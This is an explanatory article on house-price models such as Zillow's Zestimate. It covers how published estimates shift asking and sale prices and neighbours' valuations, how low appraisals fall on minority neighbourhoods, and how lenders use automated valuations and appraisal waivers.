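# How house-price models affect the prices they predict and disadvantage neighbourhoods

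## House-price models and their effects on people outside the sale

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that estimates a home's market value from data, without an appraiser's judgement. The data cover the home, its location and, most importantly, the sale prices of other homes. Statistical models of land value go back to at least 1922, according to *Governing the Ascendancy of Automated Valuation Models* (Brown and Engler, 2023), a study for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Analysts applied similar models to houses in the 1970s, and a commercial market in the estimates grew from the late 1980s, as computing became cheaper and property data easier to get.

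Brown and Engler group today's American automated valuation models (AVMs) by who uses them. Roughly two dozen providers, including CoreLogic and HouseCanary, sell estimates to mortgage lenders, who use them to quote loans and to check how much of a loan the property would cover if the borrower stopped paying. Property websites such as Zillow and Redfin publish their estimates for the public. Local tax offices use AVMs to assess homes, and companies that buy houses for quick resale use them to make offers.

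Zillow's Zestimate is the best known of these estimates. According to Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?*, it covers more than 110 million US homes, with new values several times a week. New suppliers continue to enter the market. *Can Kelley Blue Book Homes weaken Zillow’s grip on home values* (Davis, 2026) covers the entry of Kelley Blue Book, a brand Americans know for used-car prices, and *AI is Changing Home Value Estimates Beyond Zestimate* (Whiddon, 2026) describes consumers who now ask AI systems what a home is worth.

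An appraisal is another way to estimate a house's value. A licensed appraiser visits the house, picks a few recent sales of similar homes, adjusts their prices for the differences and signs a documented opinion, usually for the lender financing the purchase. By then the buyer and seller have normally agreed on a price, and the appraiser often knows it. Brown and Engler cite several analyses in which about 30 percent of such appraisals exactly matched the contract price. An appraisal costs money and covers one house at one moment, whereas Zestimates are free and always available for most homes, including those whose owners aren't thinking of selling. Zillow warns that a Zestimate is not an appraisal and cannot replace one.

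### From records to an estimate

Zillow bases its Zestimate on county and tax-assessor records, multiple listing services (the local databases where agents post homes for sale) and corrections from owners. Together, these sources supply floor area, numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, lot size, tax assessments and earlier sale prices. Zillow leaves out resales of foreclosed homes because these homes tend to sell at a steep discount.

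The next ingredient is the comparable sale, a recent sale of a similar home nearby that is used to value another home. Zillow does not publish its rule for choosing comparables. Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, tried to infer it from the four or five sales that Zillow displayed beside each home. They followed 1,346 houses in three zip codes of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, through seven roughly fortnightly snapshots in 2019. A displayed comparable was very probably a home that had sold within the past 12 months, was within 2 km of the house, and had between half and double its floor area. Among the homes that met these criteria, nearer and more similar ones were more likely to appear. A rule based on these patterns is a fairly rough approximation of Zillow's procedure. It identified four out of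 five displayed comparables, but for each one it identified, it also selected four sales that Zillow did not display.

The sales Zillow displays are also only part of the input to its price estimate. Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, collected Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh every two weeks for two years. They note that the calculation may use hundreds of comparable sales, while the website shows only the few most relevant.

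The model behind the Zestimate produces a single price estimate and a range around it. In the sales that Malik and Manzoor used to study the Zestimate's influence, the width of the range averaged 17.3 percent of the estimate. For an estimate of $315,000, the range would run from about $288,000 to $342,000.

When an owner lists a home, the asking price becomes an input to the model, and the estimate moves towards it. Among the Pittsburgh listings in Fu and colleagues' data, the average Zestimate (Zillow's price estimate) was about $223,000 just before listing, and the average asking price was about $253,000. In the first snapshot after listing, the average Zestimate was about $249,000. The model updates the estimate again after the sale is completed.

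Zillow's estimate can also change because the company has revised its model, even when nothing has happened to the house or the street. Malik and Manzoor describe a Boston home whose Zestimate for January 1, 2020 was $122,000 under one version of the model and $148,000 under the next.

### One house, three sales

The simplest price model is a linear regression, which economists call hedonic when it prices a good by its features. Writing *z* for the estimate, with floor area and bathrooms as the only features, it is

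$$z = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{area} + \beta_2 \times \text{bathrooms}$$

Each coefficient β is the price of one more unit of that feature. The usual fitting procedure chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared differences between estimates and sale prices across many past sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county's sales give a base of $100,000, plus $120 per square foot and $10,000 per bathroom. The model then estimates the price of a 1,600-square-foot house with two bathrooms as $100,000 + $192,000 + $20,000, or $312,000.

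A comparable-sales average uses the same coefficients differently. It takes *n* nearby sales at prices *p*, corrects each for its differences from the house in question, and averages:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[\,p_j + \beta_1(\text{area} - \text{area}_j) + \beta_2(\text{bathrooms} - \text{bathrooms}_j)\right]$$

Here are three invented sales, adjusted to match the house.

| Sale | Area (sq ft) | Bathrooms | Sale price | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
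|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 2 | $300,000 | +$12,000 | $312,000 |
| B | 1,700 | 2 | $330,000 | −$12,000 | $318,000 |
| C | 1,600 | 1 | $305,000 | +$10,000 | $315,000 |

The comparable-sales average is $315,000, which is $3,000 more than the regression estimate. The regression's coefficients give predicted prices of $300,000 for A, $324,000 for B and $302,000 for C. A sold for its predicted price, B for $6,000 more and C for $3,000 more, an average of $3,000 above prediction. With these adjustments, a comparable-sales average always equals the regression estimate plus the average amount by which the local sales exceeded their predicted prices.

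When a house sells for more than the model predicted, the difference may reflect something about the street that the records omit, such as a new park, or it may reflect one buyer's particular liking for the kitchen. The formula cannot distinguish the two, so it adds the same share of the difference to its estimate for the house next door in either case.

Brown and Engler describe current state-of-the-art automated valuation models (AVMs) as mostly hedonic, with corrections for regional price trends. Other AVMs estimate a price from comparable sales, as an appraiser would, or update the home's own past price with a price index. Some products run several models on one property and return the estimate with the highest statistical confidence.

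### What newer models add, and what they lack

The regression above adds $10,000 for a second bathroom, whether the house is a cottage or a mansion. Newer machine-learning methods don't have this restriction. Random forests and gradient boosted trees combine many small branching rules, and neural networks stack layers of simple calculations with a very large number of adjustable weights. These methods can let the value of a bathroom vary with the size of the house, the district and the season, without an analyst specifying how in advance. Brown and Engler find evidence that they are more accurate than plain linear regression. Zillow says that the current Zestimate comes from a neural network, and that its method uses sales from an area as large as a county so that it can apply trends from similar places to a neighbourhood with no recent sales.

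However flexible a house-price model is, it cannot recover facts missing from its data, and those facts are usually about the inside of the house. Zillow's *The Zestimate Home Value Explained* (2015) stated that nobody visits or inspects the homes, and the current page still tells owners that the estimate will not reflect remodelling they have not reported. Firks (2026), in *How Accurate Is a Zestimate?*, an estate agent's guide for sellers in Naperville, Illinois, lists what else public records miss: the quality of a renovation as opposed to the fact of one, whether the fourth bedroom is usable, and whether the lot backs onto open space or fronts a six-lane road. In Firks's experience, condition is the largest cause of the gap between an agent's figure and Zillow's, and it can make the agent's figure higher or lower. An agent has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Zillow's own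 advice to visit the home and consult professionals is consistent with it.

Photographs can help automated valuation models (AVMs) account for a property's condition. Brown and Engler report that by 2023 some providers had begun to rate condition from pictures with computer-vision models, and one company, Black Knight, let owners upload photographs when they applied to borrow against their homes. HouseCanary, which sells AVMs and has no obvious reason to understate their abilities, had estimated that an AVM alone could properly value only 40 percent of homes.

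### Reading the accuracy figures

Providers score an automated valuation model (AVM) by its percentage error, which is the gap between the estimate and the sale price, divided by the sale price. If a house estimated at $315,000 sells for $300,000, the error is 5 percent. Zillow publishes the median error, meaning half of the errors are smaller and half are larger.

Firks, quoting Zillow's data refresh of August 8, 2026, puts this median nationally at 1.78 percent when a home is on the market and at 7.20 percent when it is not. HomeLight's *What's the Most Accurate Home Value Website?* gave a similar on-market error for May, 1.74 percent.

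Kiplinger's *Zillow Moves to Improve Home Price Estimates* reports that the national error in Zillow's estimates fell from about 14 percent at the launch in 2006 to 4.5 percent by early 2019. More recently, the errors for homes on and off the market have diverged. Figures that Fu and colleagues took from Zillow in March 2022 put the error at 1.9 percent for homes on the market and 6.9 percent for homes off it. The off-market error is now slightly higher, which could equally be due to a less predictable market or a worse model.

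The same model does four times better on homes for sale mostly because it can use the seller's asking price. Zillow computes the on-market error from the last Zestimate it showed before the home went under contract, when the asking price was already among the inputs. The asking price is a very good forecast by itself. In Malik and Manzoor's data, 55 percent of homes sold at or within 1 percent of their list price, so predicting the list price would have given a median error of about 1 percent or less in those cities. Zillow's on-market error of 1.78 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well an AVM can value a house without a list price. Zillow says that the Zestimate does not simply mirror the list price, which may well be true, but the published figure is not enough to determine how much independent information the estimate adds.

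The off-market figure is the better guide to that, and it is the one that applies to most owners. Firks calculates that in Naperville, where the median sale price was $594,644, the median off-market error of 7.20 percent amounts to about $42,800 in either direction. Half of all off-market errors are larger than the median, and even among on-market homes in the Chicago area, 3.90 percent of Zestimates missed the sale price by more than 10 percent. Errors are also spread unevenly across neighbourhoods.

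Error figures of this sort have two limits. They cover only homes that sell, so nobody can score the estimates for homes that stay off the market. The error is also measured against the sale price rather than the underlying value, which is the price the home would fetch on average if no model's estimate were known. If buyers and sellers rely on the estimate, the sale price moves towards it, and the measured error shrinks without the model getting any better at valuing houses.

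### From one sale to the neighbours' estimates

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who took no part in the decision that caused it. Smoke from a factory is the textbook case. House-price models can cause externalities because the estimate for each home depends on the sales of other homes.

Suppose the buyer of house B, one of the three invented sales, had paid $340,000 instead of $330,000. B's adjusted price would rise from $318,000 to $328,000, and the average for the house being valued would rise from $315,000 to about $318,300. The owner of the house being valued took no part in the sale and may not even know that B was for sale. With *n* comparables, each extra dollar on one sale adds 1/*n* dollars to the estimate for every home that has that sale among its comparables.

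One sale usually affects the estimates of many other homes. If an owner sells about once every ten years, a rate that Malik and Manzoor mention as typical, there are ten homes for each sale in a given year. If each home's estimate draws on four or five of that year's sales, the average sale is used in forty or fifty estimates. Malik and Manzoor's own figure is lower but of the same order of magnitude. They found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by at least $2,000 each. The $10,000 difference in one sale therefore added at least $50,000 to the combined estimates of the neighbouring homes.

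Prices of similar homes on the same streets tend to rise and fall together anyway, so a correlation between sales and nearby estimates is weak evidence that the sales changed the estimates. Malik and Manzoor therefore used the strict cutoffs that determine which sales count as comparables. Two near-identical homes can share the same comparables until a new sale closes just inside 2 km of one and just outside 2 km of the other, which changes only the first home's set. They compared homes whose set had changed with matched homes whose set had not. Where the average price of the comparables rose by 2.3, 6.7 and 11.5 percent, the Zestimate rose by 1.9, 4.4 and 8.6 percent respectively, or between 0.66 and 0.83 percent for each 1 percent rise in the comparables.

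Those results suggest a spillover a little below the headline number. If one of five comparable homes sells for $10,000 more, the average of the five rises by $2,000. For homes of similar price, a response of 0.66 to 0.83 would then raise the estimate by roughly $1,300 to $1,700, or by about $1,650 to $2,100 with four comparables. The estimate would rise by the full $2,000 only if estimates followed the comparables about one for one, as they do in Malik and Manzoor's simpler comparison across homes but not in the matched one. The displayed comparables may also be a proxy for the hundreds of other sales in the calculation. The measurement is good evidence that the spillover exists and was not trivial, but weaker evidence of its size today, because it comes from three zip codes in 2019, under a model that Zillow has since replaced.

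Appraisers and agents have always worked from sales of comparable homes, so neighbours' sales affected house values long before automated valuation models. But an appraiser applies a neighbour's sale to one house, when somebody has ordered a valuation. Zillow's model applies it within days to every nearby home, and the site publishes the results where owners, buyers and anyone else can see them.

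A changed price estimate on a website helps or harms people only when a person or an institution acts on it. The effect then reaches them through prices, so economists would call it a pecuniary externality. They disagree about how much moral weight such externalities carry.

The owner of the $315,000 house looks up the estimate and sets an asking price with it in mind. A buyer who has seen the same estimate makes an offer, and the two settle. The recorded price enters the comparable sets of the houses nearby. It also becomes part of the data when the provider next retrains the model on newer sales, which resets the coefficients for homes much further away. The neighbours' estimates change, one of the neighbours decides to sell, and the process repeats with the new estimate.

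Each step after the first depends on people basing their prices at least partly on the estimate. Zillow offers the Zestimate to buyers and sellers as a starting point, but denies that it sets or influences a home's list price, and describes it as "intended to track the market, not drive it". The Zestimate does drive the market if asking and sale prices follow when an estimate changes for reasons unrelated to the house.

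## How a published estimate moves asking and sale prices

Zestimates, Zillow's published price estimates, would rise and fall with sale prices even if nobody looked at them. Zillow's model uses a home's size, its location and the prices of similar homes nearby, and buyers pay for size and location whether or not they have seen the estimate. For example, a large house near a good school gets a high estimate and sells for a high price. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the estimate affected the price.

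Comparing houses with similar recorded characteristics helps isolate the effect of an estimate, but the records omit some differences between houses. *Information Technology in the Property Market*, a study of Zillow data, reported that online estimates strongly predict sale prices even after controls for house and neighbourhood characteristics. The study made a more tentative causal claim, reporting evidence that the estimates "may have a direct impact".

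The omissions can make the comparison overstate or understate the estimate's influence. A new park raises neighbours' sale prices, which raise the estimate, and it also raises what a buyer will pay, so the comparison overstates the estimate's influence. Renovations can make the comparison understate it. A house that looks poor in the records gets a low estimate, but its owner may replace the kitchen before selling and ask for more than the records suggest.

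### Three revisions of the model

A cleaner test needs a change in the estimate that is unrelated to the house. Fu and colleagues found three such changes, when Zillow revised its model in April, June and October 2019. Each revision abruptly changed most Zestimates, and owners could not have anticipated it. The researchers detected the April and October revisions from the history graph on each home's page. The graph shows what Zillow's current model would have estimated in the past, so the past values normally stay the same from one visit to the next. In those two months, they changed for most homes. The June revision did not change the graphs, but Zillow announced it.

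The revisions serve as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that changes the suspected cause (here the estimate) and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revision raises the model's price for a second bathroom from $10,000 to $14,000. Estimates for two-bathroom houses immediately rise by $4,000 relative to those for one-bathroom houses, while the houses and their potential buyers stay the same. If the gap in asking prices between the two types then widens by $2,900, sellers have built about 73 percent of the change into their asking prices.

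Fu and colleagues did this for all recorded features at once, in two stages. The first stage predicts the estimate *z* that a home had just before listing from its features *X*, and lets the weight on each feature shift after each revision:

$$\ln z_i = \lambda_0 X_i + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \lambda_k X_i\,\text{Post}_{k,i} + N_i + C_i + \text{error}_i$$

Post*ₖ* is 1 if the estimate dates from after revision *k*, and 0 otherwise. *N* is a separate constant for each neighbourhood, and *C* is one for each city in each fortnight, so a rise common to all Boston homes in a given fortnight does not count as an effect of the estimate. The second stage relates the asking price *a* to the predicted estimate:

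$$\ln a_i = \beta \ln \hat{z}_i + \theta X_i + N_i + C_i + \text{error}_i$$

Because both prices are in logarithms, β is the percentage change in the asking price for a 1 percent change in the estimate.

The method assumes that when Zillow revised the values its model assigned to features such as bathrooms and floor area, buyers and sellers did not change their own valuations in the same way at the same moment. Fu and colleagues argue that tastes change gradually, whereas the revisions were sudden. The assumption is plausible over a few weeks but less secure over a whole year, since buyers may care more about a patio in April than in October, and a revised model fitted to fresh sales could reflect a real change in taste. The researchers therefore ran the analysis twice, once on all the 2019 listings and once on only those from about a month before to a month after each revision.

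### How sellers and buyers responded

The 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh produced 43,474 listings over the period. Fu and colleagues dropped extreme prices, homes with no Zestimate just before listing, neighbourhoods with a single listing and unusual property types. That left 38,491 listings: 19,042 in Austin, 6,303 in Boston and 13,146 in Pittsburgh. The asking-price analysis uses the 17,364 listings from 2019.

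Among those listings, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.733 percent (standard error 0.043, 95 percent confidence interval about 0.65 to 0.82). The effect was similar for houses and condominiums. In the narrow window around the revisions, with 10,492 listings, the increase was 0.579 percent (standard error 0.048). This figure is safer to use because it depends on the weaker assumption. Dropping the June revision, the only one that did not appear in the history graphs, hardly changed either result.

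A plain regression on the 2019 listings, with the same controls but without the instrument, gives 0.639. If the instrument is sound, this regression understated the effect for the full year, which fits the example of the unrecorded kitchen. In the narrow window the two methods gave similar results. In both samples sellers passed on more than half of a change in the estimate to their asking prices, which is hard to reconcile with Zillow's denial that the Zestimate influences list prices.

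The effect on buyers was harder to measure. Zillow shows the Zestimate right below the asking price, which has already raised or lowered the estimate by the time buyers see it. Fu and colleagues compared homes with the same asking price and tested whether those with a higher updated estimate sold for more. They could not use most of their data for this test. They had to exclude Austin because Texas does not require the disclosure of sale prices, and the April revision because collection dates were missing. They also kept only homes whose page they had collected within three days of listing and before the home went under contract, so that buyers' own actions could not yet have affected the estimate.

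Among the 1,059 remaining sales, a 1 percent higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.081 percent, a much smaller response than for asking prices. The standard error is 0.039, so the 95 percent interval runs from almost zero to about 0.16. Without the June revision, the effect falls to 0.054, with a standard error of 0.068, and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Including pages collected up to five days after listing raises the effect to 0.181, but by the fifth day the estimate may already reflect how the market received the home.

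Fu and colleagues found that the estimate had no significant effect on whether a home sold or how quickly. Among the 1,203 homes that went under contract, a 1 percent higher estimate was associated with a 0.136 percent shorter wait, with a standard error of 0.447. The 95 percent confidence interval implies that a 10 percent higher estimate would change a 30-day wait by about three days at most.

*Human-Algorithm Interactions* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022), an earlier version of the same research, used a different instrument, the sales of comparable homes in other neighbourhoods that fed into the estimate but that Zillow rarely displayed beside the house. Sellers were unlikely to know of those sales, so the sales should have affected the asking price only through the Zestimate. The paper found that a 1 percent higher estimate raised the asking price by 0.66 percent, raised the sale price by 0.26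 percent at a given asking price, and cut the time to a contract by 3.9 percent. The asking-price result falls between the two later ones, but the sale-price effect is three times the later figure, and the effect on waiting time lies far outside the later interval. Distant sales can reflect real changes in a city's market, which buyers may also hear about from their agents, so the earlier instrument is probably the less reliable of the two. The evidence that sellers respond to the estimate looks solid, but the separate response of buyers could be anywhere from slight to substantial.

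### Homes that Zillow valued too high or too low

Malik and Manzoor also used Zillow's revisions in these three cities, but they measured the effect on sale prices directly. For each home, they compared the Zestimate displayed when it was listed with the revised model's later estimate for the same date. They treated the revised estimate as closer to the truth. They grouped homes as having estimates that were too high if the displayed figure was more than 1 percent above the revised one, and too low if it was more than 1 percent below. They then matched homes across the groups on their features and revised estimates.

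After matching, the displayed estimates were on average 7.1 percent too high in one group and 7.1 percent too low in the other, a difference of 14.2 points. Sale prices differed by 2.22 percent (standard error 0.6 points, 2,414 sales). Dividing 2.22 by 14.2 shows that roughly 15 percent of a change in the estimate passes into the sale price, a share called the reliance. A $10,000 higher estimate therefore raises the expected sale price by about $1,500.

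Reliance was much higher for cheaper homes. Malik and Manzoor's fitted relationship implies a reliance of about 0.5 for homes worth around $50,000 and 0.1 for homes worth around $500,000. They suggest that small homes are more standardised and that their buyers and sellers may rely more on the estimate. The figure for the cheapest homes comes from a line fitted across the whole sample, so it is less certain than the average.

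The asking prices of the two groups differed by 1.4 percent (standard error 0.3 points, 7,670 listings), or about a tenth of the difference in estimates. Fu and colleagues found 58 to 73 percent of the difference for the same cities in overlapping months. One possible reason for the gap is that the revised estimate for a past date may use information from after that date, including the home's own asking price. Malik and Manzoor have to assume that it does not. If it does, matching homes on the revised estimate also partly matches them on asking price, which shrinks the measured effect. Errors in identifying which estimate the seller saw would shrink it too. Any seasonal drift in tastes could also inflate Fu and colleagues' figure, though the narrow window limits how much.

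In a Georgia State University dissertation, *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market*, Chung (2022) found that sellers whose Zestimates were too high listed at inflated prices. They later cut those prices by 2 percent on average, and their homes took three days longer to sell. They were also more likely to take their homes off the market. The homes that sold still fetched more than similar homes with Zestimates that were too low.

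That last comparison covers only the sellers for whom the high estimate worked out, because those who asked too much and withdrew their homes have no sale price. For owners as a whole, a high estimate is therefore worth less than the difference in sale prices suggests, and it could hurt someone who has to move by a certain date.

Studies disagree on whether overvalued homes sell faster. Chung found that they sold three days later, while Malik and Manzoor found that they sold about four days sooner, though with a standard error of two days. A high estimate could plausibly slow a sale by leading the seller to ask too much, or speed it up by reassuring the buyer that the price is fair. The stronger effect may differ between markets.

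### Why the figures do not multiply

Some of the results measure the effect on asking prices and others the effect on sale prices, and only some compare homes with the same asking price. The table shows Malik and Manzoor's results converted to the same scale, the percentage change in price when the published estimate is 1 percent higher.

| Source | Price that responds | Same asking price? | Response | Standard error | Homes |
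|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, all 2019 | Asking price | – | 0.733 | 0.043 | 17,364 |
| Fu and colleagues, narrow window | Asking price | – | 0.579 | 0.048 | 10,492 |
| Fu and colleagues | Sale price | Yes | 0.081 | 0.039 | 1,059 |
| Malik and Manzoor | Asking price | – | about 0.10 | 0.02 | 7,670 |
| Malik and Manzoor | Sale price | Yes | about 0.08 | 0.04 | 2,414 |
| Malik and Manzoor | Sale price | No | about 0.15 | 0.04 | 2,414 |

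The 0.081 figure is the effect of the estimate on buyers who face a given asking price, so it leaves out any effect of the seller asking for more. The product of 0.733 and 0.081, about 0.06, is therefore not the total effect of an estimate on the sale price. It would be if 0.081 were the share of the change in asking price that reached the sale price.

The total effect, which is the reliance α, has two parts:

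$$\alpha \approx d + r \times s$$

Here *d* is the direct effect of the estimate on buyers at a given asking price, *r* is the response of the asking price to the estimate, and *s* is the share of an estimate-driven rise in the asking price that buyers end up paying. Fu and colleagues measured *r* and *d* but not *s*. They found that homes with a 1 percent higher asking price sold for 0.94 percent more, but most of that difference reflects better houses, for which buyers willingly pay more. If a seller asks for more only because Zillow revised its model, the buyer gets nothing extra and has more reason to refuse. To measure *s*, the researchers would have needed a second instrument that shifts only asking prices.

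Both studies put *d* at about 0.08. If the total is 0.15, as Malik and Manzoor found, two quite different explanations fit. Fu and colleagues' *r* of 0.733 gives an *s* of about 0.1, which would mean that sellers react strongly to the estimate but most of what they add to the asking price doesn't reach the sale price. Malik and Manzoor's own *r* of 0.10 gives an *s* of about 0.7, so sellers would react little and most of the change would carry through to the sale price. The price cuts and withdrawals that Chung reports favour the first explanation.

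### A $250,000 house

Suppose a house has a Zestimate of $250,000, and at that estimate its owner would ask $250,000. Zillow then revises its model, and the estimate rises 4 percent to $260,000, although nothing about the house has changed.

The owner asks for about $7,330 more using Fu and colleagues' full-year figure, or about $5,790 more using the narrow-window figure. If the owner keeps the asking price at $250,000 and only the buyers react, the sale price rises by about $810. Malik and Manzoor's average reliance implies a total effect on the sale price of about $1,500, with a 95 percent interval of roughly $700 to $2,400. Their fitted relationship between price and reliance gives a little over $2,000 for a house of this value.

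So an owner may add $6,000 or $7,000 to the asking price and keep perhaps $1,500 to $2,000 of it. A price cut of the average size Chung found would alone remove about $5,000 of the increase, although that average covers many kinds of overvalued homes.

Zillow's median error for homes off the market is 7.2 percent, or $18,000 on a $250,000 house, so a $10,000 error is not unusual. At a reliance of 15 percent, an $18,000 error moves the sale price by $2,700 in the same direction, and either the buyer or the seller gains what the other loses. The recorded price then becomes a comparable sale. The original $10,000 revision raised the price by $1,500, so if that sale is one of five behind a neighbour's estimate, it adds $300 to their average.

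Fu and colleagues conclude from simulations that errors in published estimates fade, but in Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model they can build up. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) reports benefits for both buyers and sellers, so a shift in prices does not necessarily leave people worse off overall.

### What people do with the number

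People have some good reason to rely on the Zestimate. Most rarely buy or sell a house, so they have little practice at pricing one. Malik and Manzoor cite research from before online estimates that put errors in home valuations at between about 5 and 16 percent, a range that includes Zillow's current off-market error. An agent, the obvious alternative, has reason to suggest a low price to get a quick sale or a high one to win the client, so a free estimate from a website looks impartial by comparison.

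People also appear to adjust how much they trust the Zestimate. In their 2022 version, Fu and colleagues found that sellers followed it more closely in Austin, where sale prices are not public, and in neighbourhoods with varied housing, where a neighbour's sale is a poor guide. They followed it less where Zestimates for comparable homes nearby had missed the actual prices. This is consistent with treating the estimate as informative but fallible. However, sellers and buyers relied on it more when it was close to or above what local comparable homes suggested than when it was below. This pattern would arise if owners accepted high estimates more readily than low ones, and it would push asking prices up even if Zillow's overestimates and underestimates balanced out.

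Owners and agents settle on an asking price in conversations that price data do not record. Ala-Luopa, Jarrahi and Olsson (2024), in *Algorithms in Multi-Stakeholder Interactions*, began to study these conversations by asking agents, buyers and sellers about their experience of the Zestimate. In 2026 they published a study based on interviews with 15 property professionals. According to Kearns (2026), in *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations*, it found that automated valuations add friction to transactions, and that agents have changed how they work and how they explain differences in price to keep their clients' trust. Fifteen interviews cannot measure an effect on prices, and agents benefit from the view that the algorithm needs an expert beside it. But the friction is what one would expect if owners start from the Zestimate and agents have to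 argue from there.

Kearns quotes agents on how they argue with sellers. Daniel Kramp in New York gives sellers a range instead of one figure, sends them details of similar listings and invites them to visit those homes. Kaylie Curtis in Denver brings printed sheets of homes sold within the past 30 days, and tells sellers that listing 10 percent below market value will attract far more buyers than listing above it. Advice like this may be one reason sellers do not adjust their asking prices by the full amount when an estimate changes. An asking price is also partly a tactic, so an owner can fully believe a Zestimate and still list below it to draw competing offers.

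Michael Oliver, a broker in Tucson whom Kearns also quotes, meets sellers who bring valuations from ChatGPT or Claude as well as Zestimates. He calls automated valuations "a very informed opinion". Kramp complains that the chatbots overlook layout, views and the quality of a renovation, which is much the same as the usual complaint about the Zestimate. Consumers also ask AI systems for pricing advice, according to Whiddon. The Star's *I tried to sell my house with a chatbot* (2026) is a first-person account by an owner who bet the family's savings on AI doing better than an estate agent.

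Applying the 2019 results to chatbots would require further evidence. Zillow publishes one estimate for each house, the Zestimate, which the seller and every buyer can see. A seller and a buyer who each ask a chatbot may get different answers, and neither knows what the other was told. They would then have less of a common starting point, unless the chatbots look up the Zestimate. In that case, Zillow's errors would reach people who never visit its site.

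## How lenders, tax offices and corporate buyers act on estimates

A seller can ignore a Zestimate, but a lender's valuation limits how much a buyer can borrow, and a county's valuation affects how much tax an owner must pay. Companies that buy houses by algorithm tie prices to estimates most closely, because they offer their own estimate minus a margin. An estimate that is too low can hurt a borrower by reducing the mortgage but help an owner by reducing the tax bill.

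### When the valuation comes in below the price

A mortgage lender caps the loan at a share of the home's value, known as the loan-to-value ratio. The value in that ratio is not always the price. US lenders must use the lower of the contract price and the appraised value, as Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues explain in *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (2024), a working paper from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). If *L* is the maximum ratio, *p* the contract price and *z* the valuation, whether a person or a model produced it, then

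$$\text{loan} = L \times \min(p, z), \qquad \text{buyer's cash} = p - L \times \min(p, z)$$

Suppose a buyer and a seller agree on a price of $300,000 and the lender will lend 80 percent. The buyer expects a loan of $240,000 and has saved the other $60,000. The appraisal then comes in at $285,000, 5 percent below the price, which is close to the average shortfall among low appraisals in the FHFA data.

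| What happens next | Recorded price | Loan | Buyer's cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays the difference | $300,000 | $228,000 | $72,000 |
| Seller accepts the appraised value | $285,000 | $228,000 | $57,000 |
| They split the gap | $292,500 | $228,000 | $64,500 |
| Buyer withdraws | none | none | none |

Some lenders would still lend the full $240,000, but that is 84 percent of the appraised value, so the buyer would probably pay for mortgage insurance and a higher interest rate. The buyer can also send the lender evidence of better comparable sales and ask it to reconsider the appraisal, which may lead to a second one.

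When a lender lends 80 percent of a home's valuation, each dollar by which the valuation falls short of the agreed price adds 80 cents to the cash the buyer needs, unless the price changes. Buyers without enough savings to cover the difference have to renegotiate or walk away, so the same error does more harm where buyers have less money.

Valuation errors in purchase lending can push prices down but not up, because the lender uses the contract price when the appraisal is higher. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $300,000 for a house. An appraisal of $315,000 changes nothing. If the appraisal is $285,000 and the seller lowers the price to match, the recorded price is $285,000. Where that sale is one of five comparables, it lowers the average behind a neighbour's estimate by $3,000. If the buyer puts in more cash instead, the recorded price is $300,000 and the low appraisal has no effect on the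 neighbours.

### Who gets the low appraisals

Grodzicki and colleagues studied about 7.5 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2019, in 45,608 census tracts. A low appraisal often ends the sale, and their data include these cases because they cover loans that never closed. Appraisers valued 8.3 percent of the homes below the contract price, 28.6 percent exactly at it and 63.1 percent above it.

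Low appraisals were about 65 percent more likely in a tract where half the residents were African American than in a tract with none. The gap fell to 23 percent, or 1.9 percentage points, after controlling for the property, the comparable sales, the local market, neighbourhood characteristics such as income and home ownership, and the individual appraiser. Neighbourhood characteristics accounted for about half of the reduction, and differences between appraisers accounted for more than a quarter.

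The 23 percent is still an association, since appraisers know things about a neighbourhood that the data omit. To estimate the causal effect, Grodzicki and colleagues used each tract's African American population share in 1970 as an instrument. The 1970 share predicts today's share well, and the researchers argue that anything else today's appraisers respond to arose later. This method gave an estimate of 13 percent. The argument is plausible for a new shop or a run of recent sales, but less so for poor public services, which can last fifty years. Some of the 13 percent may therefore reflect lasting disadvantage that the controls missed.

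The effect mostly disappeared where the appraiser had worked in the tract before, or where many appraisals had been done in the tract in the previous quarter. An appraiser's general experience made no difference. Grodzicki and colleagues think this suggests that appraisers who lack local information use a neighbourhood's racial composition as a substitute, and that dislike of the neighbourhood is a less likely explanation. They call part of this evidence cursory. For appraisers with local experience, the estimated effect of moving from no African American residents to half is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 1.2. That interval includes zero, but also an effect nearly as large as the 1.25 points estimated for appraisers without local experience.

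These were human appraisers, and nearly all of them knew the contract price. Brown and Engler point out that automated valuation models (AVMs) do not use it. This makes AVMs more independent but awkward to use in the lender's formula. An estimate that is right on average but ignores the agreed price will fall below that price about half the time, compared with 8.3 percent of the time for appraisers. A lender that simply replaced the appraiser with a model would lend about half of its buyers less than they need.

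### Mortgages without an appraisal

In purchase lending, models usually serve as a check on the price. Most lenders follow conditions set by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. For some loans, the two companies waive the appraisal after assessing the house by an automated process, as Bosshardt, Doerner and Xu describe. Fannie Mae calls its waiver "value acceptance". If it accepts the submitted value, the lender can go ahead on the contract price.

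In February 2026, appraisal waivers covered 19.9 percent of Freddie Mac's purchase loans and 11.4 percent of Fannie Mae's, according to the Appraisal Institute's *Appraisals in 2026* (2026). Another 2 to 3 percent combined a waiver with data collection on the property. The Appraisal Institute represents appraisers, who lose work to waivers, but its figures come from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Waivers covered 28 percent of all loans, including refinancing, in March 2026, down from a peak of nearly 50 percent during the refinancing boom of 2021.

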